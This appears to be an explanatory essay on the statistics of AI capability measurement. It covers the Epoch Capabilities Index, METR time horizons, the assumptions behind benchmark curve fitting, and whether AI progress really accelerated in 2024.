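If the S-curve is right, ECI steps have a definite meaning. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, ten more ECI points multiply the odds of success by 2.2, whatever the model's starting score. A model at 50% would rise to 69%, and one at 95% would rise to 97.7%. These are equal gains in ability on the index, but someone who needs a reliable system might value the second far more.

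The same scores are compatible with very different intervals between models' abilities. Suppose three models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and score 27%, 50% and 73% on some benchmark. An analyst could relabel the abilities exponentially, as 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and adjust the curve relating ability to score to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but the second gain in ability would now be 2.7 times the first. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites work going back to Lord in 1975 for the general result that any order-preserving change to the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model.

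The ECI rules out such relabelling by requiring every benchmark's curve to have the same shape, though each curve can be shifted or stretched. Epoch AI keeps this assumption in its current method. Lewis sees little reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all share one shape. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

### One picture on two axes

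METR's time horizon and the ECI are related in much the same way as the two sets of labels. METR's formula uses the logarithm of the horizon where the ECI's uses ability, so steady growth on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested the connection on models with both measurements. The researchers fitted a straight line between estimated ability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest. The relation had an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. By their formula, the horizon doubles about every 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points that Epoch quotes. At 5 points per doubling, a rise of 15 points a year is equivalent to an eightfold yearly increase in the horizon.

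The two graphs still differ greatly on the size of individual steps. In the paper's longer series, the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lewis estimates that the later gap is about 30 times the earlier one when measured in minutes of time horizon. Yet many people found the later jump less impressive. The paper suggests that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump seem less impressive, or that sparse early data distorted the estimate. Lewis suggests that the index never measured impressiveness.

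Minutes form a ratio scale, but capability may not be proportional to them. Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, which he finds absurd.

He proposes that the exponential growth in the horizon comes from the human times used to measure it, since the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder. On this view, each doubling of the horizon is a roughly equal step in ability. Human times also depend on who does the tasks. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its other testers on tasks taken from METR's code.

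If a straight line relates the ECI to the logarithm of the horizon, either both are linear in AI progress or neither is. The line leaves 15% of the variation unexplained, so the two can differ only to a limited extent. This counts against the view of a commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, who considers the ECI much more likely than the logarithm of the horizon to be linear in progress.

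### Benchmarks shaped by the models they measure

Designers choose tasks that separate the models available at the time, so the benchmarks change along with the models. If progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores on the new benchmarks could keep rising as quickly as before. The ECI estimates each benchmark's slope to correct for this, but the correction again relies on the shared curve.

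Lewis thinks this may explain the apparent acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models. If these benchmarks shifted the index's measure of general ability towards reasoning, models that were good at reasoning would seem to improve faster.

Using Epoch's code, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the fit's penalty on large values. These figures come from an older fitting method than Epoch's current one. Lewis acknowledges that the difference could also be an estimation error. Most of the tested models are recent and score near the maximum on old benchmarks, so the slopes of those benchmarks are hard to estimate and may come out too low. He calls his evidence far from conclusive.

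The time horizon could have a similar flaw. About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and most of the others are longer projects that combine many such actions. If a project has ten steps and a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on the whole project rises from 35% to 60%. The same improvement raises scores much more on long tasks than on short ones, but METR fits a single curve to both.

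Better results on short tasks can lower a model's horizon. When Lewis changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its horizon fell by about 25%. The curve became steeper to fit the perfect results on short tasks, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

If both measures switch from easy old tasks to sharper new ones, their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it appears. However, both show rapid progress up to GPT-4 and then a pause. A single change in the tasks would explain a slow period followed by a fast one, but not the fast period before it. There are too few early scores to settle the question.

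### Tests that could settle part of the dispute

Lewis grants that replacing the S-curve with another shared curve would change the broad picture little. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with its own rank order, so a graph of the ranks alone would look similar. But a correlation that high can still hide an acceleration, so it is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

A commenter on the essay proposed three more direct tests:

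- Refit the ECI with other common curves and see whether the speed-up survives.
- Score each model only on benchmarks that are older than the model.
- Let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before it and models released after it.

In reply, Lewis predicted that the speed-up would still appear with a different curve and would shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. He would not count that as proof of a real acceleration, since the same distortion could affect every version. If the speed-up disappeared, he would take that as much stronger evidence that the acceleration was not real. He had not refitted the index on earlier or later benchmarks, because with so little data even a real change of pace could disappear.

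Nobody appears to have published any of these tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closest by comparing curves, but it reports only how well each curve fits, not the trend each produces.

When the first test is run on the invented scores, progress in the second year is about as fast as in the first with the S-curve, but about a fifth slower with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%. The straight line can start rising at any level of ability, so it fits the Middle and Late scores on G and H exactly, however far apart in ability the two models are. That leaves only the other six benchmarks to determine the pace. Real data include far more models, so the choice of curve may matter less.

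In Epoch's fit of two joined lines, the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. If true progress was steady, the scale would have to be so distorted that a point gained after the break represented only 54% as much improvement as one gained before it. Lewis suggests using simulated data to find out how much the benchmarks' curves must differ to produce a false speed-up. If it took larger differences than real benchmarks show, the case for a real acceleration would be stronger.

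### Averages and trimmed averages

Like index points, percentage points do not represent equal amounts of progress. *Artificiality's First Exam* notes that a mean is well justified on an interval scale. Averaging benchmark scores assumes that a point is worth the same on every benchmark and at every level. Trimming removes some of the scores but makes the same assumption about the rest.

One reasonable alternative is to convert each score *s* into log-odds, ln(*s* / (100 − *s*)), before averaging. This gives more weight to gains near 0 and 100%. The table compares the second year of the invented example with the first on both scales.

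| Method | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 24% faster | 31% faster |
| IQM of levels | 19% slower | 10% slower |
| Median of levels | 21% slower | 6% slower |
| IQM of changes | 12% faster | 8% slower |
| Median of changes | 19% faster | 8% slower |

Both methods that trim changes show a speed-up in percentage points but a slowdown in log-odds. In log-odds, the gains on G and H are by far the largest of the second year, so trimming removes both. In percentage points, H's gain of 13 is unremarkable and stays in. The scale affects which scores count as extreme, so trimming can't make up for a poor choice of scale.

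### Claims that don't need equal steps

Rankings need only an ordinal scale, and they stay fairly stable when both the data and the statistical model change. *Messier* (2026) collects test results for AI agents from a different mix of benchmarks than the ECI's. It fits a simpler statistical model, with a difficulty for each task but no separate slopes. Its ranking of 74 AI models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's. The correlations for programming and mathematics were almost the same.

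Comparing gains within a narrow part of one scale is also fairly safe, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. The main difficulty is then noise, as with the small gaps between recent models on the ECI.

Comparisons between scales are riskier. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI's indices for separate fields can't show which field has progressed faster over the long term, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. They can still show a sudden jump in one field.

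Claims about concrete tasks don't depend on whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress. An example is the claim that no model could solve a certain problem in 2025 and that one solved it in 2026. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking such milestones and placing old and new models' outputs side by side to show how much the newer outputs have improved.

Lewis considers economic figures the least bad summary of overall progress, since money is measured in a real unit and people care about it directly. But having a real unit doesn't make a trend safe to extrapolate. A commenter pointed out that, on its current path, Anthropic's revenue would equal the output of the rest of the world economy in about three years.
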